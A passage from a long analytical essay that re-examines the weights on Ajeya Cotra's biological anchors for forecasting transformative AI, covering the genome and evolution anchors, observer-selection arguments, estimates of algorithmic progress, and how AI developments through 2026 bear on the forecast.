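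The cost is $80 million if all 750 megabytes matter. It falls to about $8 million if only the 47 megabytes of preserved DNA that may concern the brain matter, and to slightly more than $1 million if only 5 megabytes do. Using a smaller genome size therefore lowers the anchor's compute, but it also makes the failures of 2020 stronger evidence against the anchor.

The cost determines the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one view divided by its probability under another. Suppose the chance that nobody would have built such a model by 2020 was 95 percent if it cost $200 million and 40 percent if it cost $2 million. The ratio is then about 0.4, which would cut a 20 percent weight on the genome anchor to about 10 percent. If the lower cost was instead $80 million, with a chance of 85 percent, the ratio is 0.9 and the weight falls only to 18 percent. These probabilities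 are guesses, but they show how much the test depends on the cost.

Developers have since built models that learn new games. Cotra had considered GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but thought a person could do most of those tasks from the description alone. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent on a huge range of simulated three-dimensional worlds with hidden rules, such as two objects that turn into a third when they touch. The agent adapted within minutes to worlds it had never seen, about as fast as trained human players, by using its memory of earlier tries while its parameters stayed fixed.

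The agent had 265 million parameters in its main version and more than 500 million in its largest. Both numbers are smaller than the number of bytes in the genome and well below the 3 billion parameters Cotra assumed. This suggests that she overestimated how large a network must be to learn new skills, at least for tasks this short. During training, the agent had at most six 40-second tries to learn a world, while her example took an hour. The experiment also can't distinguish the two views, because an ordinary network this small already has about as many parameters as the genome anchor allows.

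Language models have now learned much less familiar games. In March 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that tests general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions, rules or stated goals (ARC Prize, 2026). People could solve all of them, and the best AI scored 0.26 percent. About six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With that software, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

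This result removes any reason to think that learning new skills from experience is beyond existing methods, but it doesn't restore the case for the genome anchor. Cotra's test was about the price of training, and OpenAI trained Astra as a general model for many purposes, so its success doesn't show how cheaply someone could have trained a game player. The human players got through about nine games in 90 minutes, so each game takes minutes to learn, and the rules never change. If models acquired this ability mostly from short tasks, the result supports the short-horizon anchor more than the genome anchor. Since the fair comparison was never very strong, the mouse test should now have little effect on the weights in either direction.

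### A short description can be expensive to find

The genome anchor assumes that the compute needed to find a design depends on the design's length. Encryption keys are a counterexample. A common type is only 128 bits (16 bytes) long, but guessing one could take up to 3e38 tries, which even at one FLOP per try is more compute than the long-horizon anchor's median. The key is hard to find because a guess with 127 correct bits is no better than a guess with none. A network with billions of parameters can be much easier to find, because training can improve all the parameters a little at a time and each improvement shows up in the results.

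A forecaster needs to know how much a partly correct design helps. Cotra's formula assumes that it helps about as much as it does in ordinary networks. If the useful designs depend on many parts being right together, the search could take vastly more attempts, and a forecaster could not tell this from the size of the genome.

Natural selection appears to have used a great deal of computation to produce the human genome. Cotra estimates that evolution performed 1e41 FLOP to produce a 750-megabyte genome, about 30 million times the genome anchor's median. The same is true on a smaller scale of the last step to humans. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about 2 percent, or 15 megabytes, and if 8.2 percent of that matters, the useful difference is little more than one megabyte. Our ancestors' brains performed an estimated 2e33 to 2e34 FLOP while that difference evolved. That is up to 1e28 FLOP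 per byte, which is about the lifetime anchor's median.

Today's genome also lacks much of what evolution tried. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the preserved DNA that doesn't code for proteins has appeared or disappeared in about the last 130 million years. Natural selection must have found and lost a lot of useful DNA that no living animal carries. But selection also shaped bones, blood and resistance to disease, and it used compute wastefully, so we can't tell from these figures how much compute a developer would need.

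### What the genome relies on

A newborn inherits more than the 750 megabytes in its genome. DNA is useless without a cell to read it, so someone with a complete mammoth genome but no suitable egg could not grow a mammoth. A fertilised egg contains the molecules that copy and translate genes, and in mammals the mother's body supplies nutrients, hormones and a stable environment.

The egg and womb probably add little information that is specific to intelligence. People grow in much the same kind of egg and womb yet differ widely in ability, and those differences are partly genetic. Differences between people can't show how much information all eggs share. But mice and people share most of the machinery for reading genes, so that machinery can't easily explain why people are cleverer than mice. For an AI developer, the equivalent of this machinery is the hardware and software that turn a compact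 design into a working network, much of which already exists.

Development may matter more. Hamidi and Khajehabdollahi (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, stress that an organism benefits from how its parts organise themselves as it grows, as well as from its genetic blueprint. Genes can also rely on the environment. A gene that makes infants look at faces doesn't need to describe each face, because the people around the child supply them. An AI developer can provide some of this environment through training data, but would have to work out which parts of it the genome relies on.

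Mice are a problem for the anchor's central comparison because they have about as much DNA as people, so genome size cannot be used to work out what it takes to make a person instead of a mouse. An onion has about five times as much as either. But Rands and colleagues found that only 2.2 percent of the human genome has stayed under selection in both species since mice and people diverged. Another 6 percent, about 46 megabytes, is useful in people but has no preserved counterpart in mice. Nobody knows how much of that 6 percent affects the brain.

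Cotra may also have been wrong to compare the genome to a model's trained parameters. An adult brain holds what it has learned in its synapses, and the genome mostly sets up the learning. The genome may be closer to the design of the network and the training procedure, as in the two-level model that Roodman favoured.

The original comparison works better for a model like DeepMind's agent, which learns in its memory while its parameters stay fixed. Its parameters correspond to the genome and its memory to the synapses. But the brain has at least 100,000 times as many synapses as the genome has bytes, while models of this kind usually have more parameters than memory. Researchers would have to build models with more memory than parameters to match the strict reading.

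### What genome size does to each weight

The long-horizon anchor should lose the most weight. It assumes that nearly all of a brain-sized network's 6.5e14 attempts must last months or years, but evolution could store at most 6e9 bits from all its long trials. If gradient descent learns those lessons about as efficiently as it learns others, far fewer long attempts should be enough. If it learns them much less efficiently, the long-horizon anchor could still be right, but the inefficiency would have to raise the requirement to about 30,000 times the genome anchor. That is possible, so the long-horizon anchor should keep some weight, perhaps 10 percent, down from 15.

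Most of those five points should go to the medium horizon, since the loose reading gives an average horizon of an hour and a half. Raising the medium horizon from 30 to 33 percent and the short horizon from 20 to 22 percent would be reasonable. The short horizon gains weight because, if only a few megabytes of the genome were for the brain, even less would be left to learn over long periods.

The genome anchor's weight can stay at 10 percent. The mouse test is now only weak evidence against it, but the strict reading is still unlikely, and the loose reading overlaps with the medium-horizon anchor. Its median should probably be about 3e32 FLOP instead of 3e33, because most DNA does nothing for the brain.

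Genome size hardly affects how much weight the lifetime anchor deserves. The genome is too small to hold detailed wiring for everything adults can do, so babies must learn some of it. But 47 megabytes can hold about eight million words of text, so a newborn could still have a substantial head start. A compact learning rule might also take a very long time to discover. The anchor's 5 percent weight should depend on evidence about the brain itself.

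This argument does not justify changing the 10 percent weight on the evolution anchor or the 10 percent probability that none of the anchors is high enough. Both depend on how hard it is to find a working design, and the length of the design is poor evidence about that.

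## Whether evolution sets an upper limit

Natural selection is the only search known to have found human intelligence. Cotra reasoned that because selection was blind, researchers who know what they are looking for should manage it with the same compute, 1e41 FLOP. She gave 10 percent each to the evolution anchor and to none of the anchors, so she saw even odds that this much compute would be enough if a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting years fell short.

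People who expect transformative AI this century rely on the argument that evolution sets an upper limit on the compute needed. Karnofsky wrote on his blog Cold Takes that, if Cotra's trends hold, even the largest amounts of compute she considered would probably become affordable before 2100. If one of those amounts is a true upper limit, the forecast has a latest plausible date.

### The argument step by step

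Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined an older version of the argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had used to show that human-level AI was feasible. Adapted to Cotra's anchor, it runs as follows:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence.
2. A rerun would cost about 1e41 FLOP, including everything besides brains that a computer would have to simulate.
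3. Earth was not extraordinarily lucky, so a rerun would usually succeed.
4. Researchers with that much compute could, within a few years, set up a search at least as efficient as natural selection.

So 1e41 FLOP is probably enough. The first premise is not in dispute. If a forecaster gives the claims about cost, luck and set-up an 80 percent chance each and treats them as independent, the argument has a 51 percent chance of holding, which is close to Cotra's even odds. She did not get her figure this way, but the calculation shows how much an objection to any one claim should matter.

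### How wasteful natural selection was

Natural selection favored intelligence only when it helped animals survive and reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a smarter animal may need more energy or take longer to mature, and that in a very dangerous environment it may die before it benefits from what it learns. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Evolution also kept repeating mutations that had always been lethal, and it could get stuck on a mediocre design that an engineer would notice and abandon.

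Cotra adds that the number of animals alive depended on how many their surroundings could feed, which was probably far more than an efficient search needs. Reproductive success was also a noisy test of an animal's abilities, since a clever animal could easily starve or fall ill before reproducing.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that researchers who avoided this waste could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose among these figures. Five orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's 1e41 FLOP to 1e36, close to the medium-horizon anchor. Twenty-five would leave 1e16 FLOP, which a laptop can perform in a few hours, so a reduction that large is possible only if evolution's true compute was far above 1e41 FLOP.

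Cotra left the anchor at 1e41 despite the likely reductions in compute, partly because a lower figure would fall below the long-horizon anchor, which would be odd for a hypothesis that researchers' methods are less efficient than gradient descent. The anchor therefore has a likely margin of several orders of magnitude against the objections.

### What a rerun would cost

Nematodes account for nearly all of the 1e41 FLOP, although people are not descended from them. Shulman and Bostrom date the last common ancestor of people, octopuses and nematodes, a tiny wormlike creature, to at least 560 million years ago. Cotra's count covers 600 million years, so at most 40 million of them can belong to our own wormlike ancestors. Those years contribute about 7e39 FLOP, and later ancestors were far less numerous than worms, so leaving out the other worms would lower the anchor by at least one order of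 magnitude. Including them in an upper limit is still reasonable, because other animals were part of the environment in which our ancestors evolved.

A count without nematodes gives a similar or higher total. Shulman and Bostrom started from about 1e19 insects with up to 100,000 neurons each and added a factor of ten for other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons at any one time for a billion years. Simulating each neuron at 1 FLOP per second, about the least compute of any method they consider, takes 3e41 FLOP in total. A simple single-neuron model needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, which raises the total to 3e44, and their most detailed models raise it to about 3e51. They report 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP per second for a run lasting one year, but their inputs put the lower end at 1e34. The total therefore depends much more on how detailed the neuron model is than on which animals a forecaster counts.

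Another way to check the total is to start from energy. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil used Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The Earth receives about 4e24 joules from the sun each year. Erdil calculated how many bits that energy could erase, then reduced the figure because living things compute far less efficiently than physics allows and use only a small part of the sunlight. The result was about 1e45 FLOP over a billion years.

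In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of the human body or brain. They assumed that an average joule of sunlight powered less computing than a joule used by a person.

| Method | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6e41 FLOP | 6e46 FLOP |
| Efficiency of the human body | 2e37 FLOP | 2e40 FLOP |
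| Efficiency of the human brain | 9e37 FLOP | 6e40 FLOP |

Their upper bounds are a little below Cotra's 1e41, and their best guesses are about a thousand times lower. But at the brain's efficiency, all the sunlight from a billion years could power about 2e47 FLOP, so the lower totals depend on subtracting large amounts of energy that never powered any computing. The estimate is some evidence that 1e41 is not far too low for the brains alone.

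A rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, argued that nobody can calculate what a neuron does without also calculating what the animal sees and touches, just as a program that learns Go by playing has to keep track of the board. He could not say how detailed the environment would have to be. Running the video game *Minecraft* takes about 5e11 FLOP per second, while simulating a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far beyond any supercomputer.

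Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running *Minecraft* throughout evolution would add only 5e27 FLOP, and an existing simulation of the atmosphere 4e29, both trivial beside 1e41. But one copy of *Minecraft* could not serve 1e21 animals, and giving each its own copy would take about 5e48 FLOP. Using as much compute for the environment as for brains, 1e25 FLOP per second, would only double the total, and would be enough to run one copy of *Minecraft* for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. The highest estimate they found, 1e60 FLOP, came from a blogger who supposed that a computer would have to simulate every atom in living things and their surroundings, at one FLOP per atom per second.

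Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would be a copy of nature, since an artificial one could reward reasoning directly and leave out most of the physics. This is a good reply, but it bases the argument on a guess about what might work instead of on what evolution did. Partly for that reason, Ahuja and Schmidt gave up looking for the simplest world that would be sufficient after about fifteen hours.

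### Knowing where to search

Even with a suitable world, researchers would have to decide which designs the search could reach. In *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, Lin (2022) argued that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that is small enough to search and contains one capable of general intelligence. Brains have complicated feedback connections and change their structure during life, and Lin thought that evolution had searched a much larger range of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover. If the set contains no capable design, the search will fail however much compute it uses, and if the set is too large, 1e41 FLOP may not be enough.

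A simulation of evolution that modeled every atom of organisms and their environment would not require researchers to specify what a brain can be like, because brains would develop from chemistry as they did on Earth, but it would take something like 1e60 FLOP. Rerunning evolution with 1e41 FLOP is possible only if researchers decide in advance which features of brains and bodies matter.

Researchers need a set of designs that includes something as useful as the human brain, not necessarily the brain itself. But Shah's question about why nobody had evolved a simulated worm with 302 neurons for a few dollars suggests that the set-up is difficult even when compute is no obstacle. A reader who replied to Lin thought the disagreement came down to intuition about whether brains have some special design that researchers would fail to reach. He estimated that Lin put the chance of this at about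 50 percent and Cotra at 10 percent, and he put it at 5 percent at most.

### Whether Earth was lucky

Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observer selection effect, in which the conditions needed to make an observation limit what observers can see. If Earth was one of very many tries, a rerun of evolution could need far more compute than evolution used on Earth.

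Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate two rules for this kind of reasoning with a coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- The Self-Sampling Assumption is to reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 percent after tails, so heads has a probability of 100/101.
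- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Ten people would be in the first ten rooms either way, so heads and tails are equally likely.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the worry about luck almost disappears. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence is overwhelming evidence that evolving intelligence isn't extremely hard. But by the same rule, anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that people evolved is no evidence either way, and Shulman and Bostrom looked for other facts that might be evidence.

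Some abilities evolved more than once. Octopuses, crows and elephants all use tools, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Octopuses evolved their large nervous systems separately from us. Humans would be here to ask how likely intelligence was to evolve even if octopuses were stupid, so octopus intelligence is evidence that evolution can get from a worm to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck.

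Shulman noted in a set of slides that this evidence leaves three possibilities open: human intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from animals like crows to people is hard, or the shared wormlike ancestor happened to have an unusually good nervous system to build on. Nervous systems like ours evolved only once, so all the ancestor's descendants could have inherited this advantage, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The fact that no other species has reached human ability is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, since the first species to do so may prevent others from following.

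The timing of evolution also limits how much luck was involved. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which burglars have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Some locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours. Among the few burglars who succeed, the average time spent on each hard lock is about the same, however hard the lock is, and so is the average time left at the end.

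Earth is 4.5 billion years old and might stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion, roughly a fifth of the total. If evolution had to pass *n* hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet's habitable life, the chance of finishing with a fifth of the time left is 0.8 to the power *n*, or 21 percent for seven steps and about 1 percent for twenty. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and with seven, about one would fall in the period since the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one happened after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball 2025) describes recent research suggesting that even the supposed hard steps may not have been so improbable.

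Erdil turned this into a correction to the compute estimate. With *n* hard steps, the chance of success grows as the *n*th power of the time available. Hanson's estimates imply roughly one expanding civilisation for every 1e20 planets, so a single planet would need about 10^(20/*n*) times as long to have a good chance. That is 100 times as long for ten steps, about 700 times for seven and 1e10 times for two. A developer doesn't have to repeat the origin of life, so the correction applies only if at least one of the hard steps came after the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. The inefficiencies of natural selection could plausibly offset a correction of 1,000 times, but not one of 1e10.

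### How the objections move the weights

Each row below changes one of the three 80 percent figures, except the last, which changes all three. The 20 points above the long-horizon anchor are then divided accordingly.

| View | Cost | Luck | Set-up | Evolution | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| The thermodynamic estimate is right | 90% | 80% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
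| Evolution may need a detailed world | 60% | 80% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| The Self-Indication Assumption is right | 80% | 100% | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Earth may have been very lucky | 80% | 50% | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Researchers may not know where to search | 80% | 80% | 50% | 6% | 14% |
| All three doubts | 60% | 50% | 50% | 3% | 17% |

The percentages in the middle columns are guesses. The doubt about set-up seems the most serious for a forecast, because neither extra compute nor the wastefulness of natural selection resolves it. Giving 80 percent to cost, 85 percent to luck and 60 percent to set-up leaves 8 percent of the weight on the evolution anchor and 12 percent on no anchor.

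Sempere suggested changes of between 0.1 and 10 percent, with the largest for someone who moves the evolution anchor's entire weight to much later dates. That change would bring the weight on "none of the anchors" to 20 percent. A forecaster who goes higher, to the 25 percent that Cotra considered defensible or the 50 percent that she did not, must also doubt the neural network anchors. Lin's objection could justify some of that doubt, since a missing ingredient in current designs would affect ordinary training too.

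A different mistake is to lower the weight on the evolution anchor because gradient descent is efficient, but not the weight on no anchor being enough. Hobbhahn did this in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, where the two weights are 3 and 10 percent. These imply that if every smaller anchor proved insufficient, evolution's compute would have only a 23 percent chance of being enough. An argument that evolution was inefficient is a reason to lower both weights.

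These choices hardly affect the early part of a forecast. On Cotra's trends, developers could afford about 1e35 FLOP in 2020-equivalent compute by 2050. That is a millionth of the evolution anchor's median, so the anchor adds almost nothing to the probability of human-level AI by then. If extra weight on "none of the anchors" is taken proportionally from every anchor, the probability falls for all dates, but by more percentage points for later ones.

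| Weight on none | By 2031 | By 2052 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in Cotra's forecast | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 20%, with all the extra from evolution | 10% | about 49% | at least 70% |
| 25%, with the extra from every anchor | 8% | 42% | 67% |
| 50%, with the extra from every anchor | 6% | 28% | 44% |

The last column also depends on Cotra's assumption that a requirement above every anchor rules out transformative AI this century. She called this somewhat conservative, and a new method could need far less compute. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Lin could imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much more than thirty years, while Yudkowsky expected new methods to bring AI sooner than Cotra's anchors imply. A forecaster who assigns a 25 percent probability to none of the anchors therefore also needs to estimate how often such breakthroughs happen, and evidence about worms or planets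 doesn't help with that estimate.

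## What AI progress since 2020 says about the weights

Cotra chose her weights when the largest language model was GPT-3, which took about 3e23 FLOP to train (Astral Codex Ten rounds this to 1e23). Developers have since used thousands of times as much compute on a single model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its co-founder Greg Brockman said he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). But Cotra's target was AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, and no model has done that.

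### Elimination and surprise

If developers train models with a given amount of compute and don't get transformative AI, it probably requires more. Under the rule behind Cotra's 2020 discount, each anchor then loses the part of its distribution at or below that amount, and its weight shrinks in proportion to the probability removed.

Suppose each anchor's distribution is log-normal with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and developers have made full use of 1e30 FLOP without success. The lifetime anchor loses 84 percent of its distribution, the short horizon 31 percent, the genome anchor 4 percent and the medium horizon 1 percent. After rescaling, the lifetime anchor's weight falls from 5 percent to just under 1, and the short horizon's from 20 to about 16. The other anchors share the eight or nine percentage points lost. Elimination would therefore shift less than a tenth of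 the probability after more than six orders of magnitude of growth in compute.

Surprising successes can move the weights faster, and in the other direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a model trained with 1e30 FLOP has a 60 percent chance of being able to do a day's programming if the short-horizon anchor is right, and a 20 percent chance if the long-horizon anchor is right. Seeing such a model succeed would multiply the odds of the short-horizon anchor against the long-horizon anchor by 3, from 20:15 to 60:15.

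AI progress since 2020 is hard to use for weighting the anchors because they estimate how much compute is enough for human-level AI but give almost no information about what a model can do with less. Cotra admitted this in 2022. Her framework compared models with animals, and she had no idea how well mice would program if people had bred them for it over thousands of years.

### Training runs in 2020-equivalent compute

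To apply either update, a forecaster has to convert current training runs into 2020-equivalent compute. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, made up of 3.6 times more compute and algorithms that are 3 times more efficient. Six years of that growth from GPT-3 gives

3e23 × 10.7^6 ≈ 5e29 FLOP

which is about fifty times the lifetime median and a twentieth of the short-horizon median.

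More recent figures change both parts of the calculation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Compounding that rate from GPT-3 to 2026 gives about 5e27 FLOP, more than any known run has used. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3e27 FLOP for a leading model of 2026. It is safer to start from 1.3e27 and multiply it by the gain from better algorithms.

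That gain is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collected the published estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, counting improvements in data as well as algorithms, was tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Each row below applies one rate for six years to a run of 1.3e27 FLOP.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain since 2020 | 2020-equivalent compute |
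|---|---|---|
| 1.13 times a year (threefold, corrected for selection bias) | 2 | 3e27 |
| 1.26 times a year (Cotra's assumption, halving every three years) | 4 | 5e27 |
| 2 times a year (low end of Ho's interval) | 64 | 8e28 |
| 3 times a year (the rate Alexander uses) | 730 | 9e29 |
| 10 times a year (Ho's best guess) | 1 million | 1e33 |
| 50 times a year (high end of Ho's interval) | 16 billion | 2e37 |

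The results range from a little below the lifetime median to a little below the long-horizon median. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how much compute developers used can't be sure which anchors they have passed.

The correction in the top row comes from Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The threefold estimate rests on a statistical model that divides the improvement in language models between larger training runs and the passage of time. If developers with smaller runs tend to have better algorithms in any given year, the model's estimate of the effect of scale is too low and its estimate of the effect of time is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give some evidence of this, and on a first pass Whitfill thought the rate could be about nine times too high. Dividing threefold annual growth by nine on a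 logarithmic scale gives 13 percent a year.

Other estimates are surely too high for this purpose. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the rate of decline in the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of ability. Developers can cut that amount by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho points out that this reduces the compute needed to match an existing level but doesn't let anyone surpass it with the same compute. Cotra's requirement is for the first transformative model, and no better model will exist to train it on.

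2020-equivalent compute may not be a single number, because the gain from better algorithms can depend on the scale of training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the design it replaced. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP makes it more than 20,000 times as efficient, though that is more than five orders of magnitude beyond the older design's largest run. They attribute 88 percent of the gains at 2023 scale to two changes, the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data that followed DeepMind's Chinchilla. GPT-3 was a transformer, so Cotra's 2020 algorithms already included the first of these changes.

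Ho also doubted his own estimate. Tenfold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. He thought better training data explained much of the gain. He was also unsure whether progress had been as fast before late 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. Threefold progress a year for the four years before that and tenfold a year for the two years since would give a total gain of about 8,000-fold and a 2020-equivalent of 1e31 FLOP. The best central range seems to be 1e30 to 1e31 FLOP, which puts the largest training runs of 2026 at or just below the short-horizon median.

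At Alexander's growth rate, the lifetime anchor's median compute became attainable in late 2024. Cotra allowed researchers two to five years to learn to use a given amount of compute, so the absence of transformative AI will not count fully against that median until about 2029. So far, it counts very little against the short-horizon anchor.

### Why the 2020 forecast was too late

In his retrospective, Alexander examines why Cotra's forecast was right about so much but had a median some twenty years too late. Cotra expected effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and the observed rate was 200 percent. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in effective compute growth.

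Her assumptions about money and hardware held up well. At the price she predicted, a billion dollars would have bought 4e26 FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5e26 that year. Her trends give 7e26 FLOP for 2026, about half the estimate for a leading model. But she expected algorithms to become 4 times as efficient from 2020 to 2026, and they improved about threefold a year, or about 730 times over the whole period.

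She warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She expected it to be slower for transformative AI than for image recognition, but Alexander notes later research suggesting that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and up to ten times faster on hard ones.

The faster growth moves every anchor's date, and it moves the expensive anchors most.

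| Anchor | Median becomes affordable, Cotra's 2020 trends | Median reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2043 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2047 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2062 | 2034 |
| Evolution | mid-2070s | 2037 |

At the observed growth rate, the dates for the lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen years apart instead of nearly fifty. This supports Alexander's view that the weights mattered less than the growth rate. He adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium horizon barely changes Cotra's result. In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch AI's data and got a median of 2030 instead of 2043 without changing the distribution over requirements.

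However, the dates after about 2031 are too early because spending can't keep growing at this rate. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If the largest run of 2026 cost $1 billion, one in 2030 would cost $150 billion and one in 2031 more than $500 billion, above Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of GDP. Growth would then depend on cheaper chips and better algorithms. The weights on the long-horizon and evolution anchors could still move the later part of the forecast by many years.

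### How Cotra changed her mind

In 2020, Cotra put about a 15 percent chance on transformative AI by 2036 and her median at 2050. In 2022, she revised her forecast to 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. She calculated that raising the 2036 figure from 15 to 35 percent implies a likelihood ratio of about 3, meaning that what she had learned since 2020 was about three times as probable if transformative AI would arrive by 2036 as if it would not.

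The most important change was that Cotra required less of the AI. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because AI that speeds up AI research would soon produce AI that could do the rest. For example, if researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, models that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year.

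This also changed her view of the horizon. Her case for long horizons had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but a programming model doesn't need that ability. Developers can train it on enormous amounts of code, most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, and the model can test many small changes quickly. Cotra hadn't seen evidence that efficient learning took little compute to train, but she had decided that it could come later, after less flexible models had sped up research.

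Cotra therefore added a "GPT-N" anchor, for a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor. Training compute is proportional to the horizon, so the shorter horizon reduces the short-horizon median to about 3e29 FLOP. The Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters gives a higher figure for a brain-sized model, about 1e31. In 2020-equivalent compute, the largest runs of 2026 probably lie between these two figures, so the next few years will test this anchor more directly than any of her others.

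She also made smaller changes in both directions. She had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, and progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, both of which pointed to earlier human-level AI. Her forecast also had to account for two reasons to expect it later. Chinchilla implied that a brain-sized model needed more data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products.

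Choosing an easier target shifts weight to the lower-compute anchors without any new evidence about how much compute the original target requires, so a forecaster who keeps the original definition should not copy that shift. The easier target is justified if AI that automates AI research quickly leads to AI that transforms the economy. One reader objected that research depends on experiments, which need compute, so faster researchers would soon be waiting for results. Ho similarly argues that if most efficiency gains appear only at larger scale, researchers can't improve algorithms quickly without also increasing training compute. He thinks this makes runaway progress less likely but still possible.

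The best evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, where Cotra now works. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI's help with research causes about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version.

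Cotra's timelines have shortened again. In January 2026, she gave a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, according to a summary of her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. By August, in *Hurtling through 2026*, she judged that AI was passing her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also said that the debate most urgently needed far more and better evidence. The word "naively" shows that she was describing where a trend leads if it continues. She had not published new anchor weights.

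### Task length is not training horizon

METR also measures how long a task AI can complete. It gives models software tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results:

| Model | Released | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
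| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

Alexander uses these measurements to judge the horizon anchors. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are nearing tasks that take a day, yet they are not transformative, so he rules out the short horizon. He also thinks models are unlikely to need a horizon of years, because people can usually split a long project into shorter ones, and many employees stay at an AI company for less than a year.

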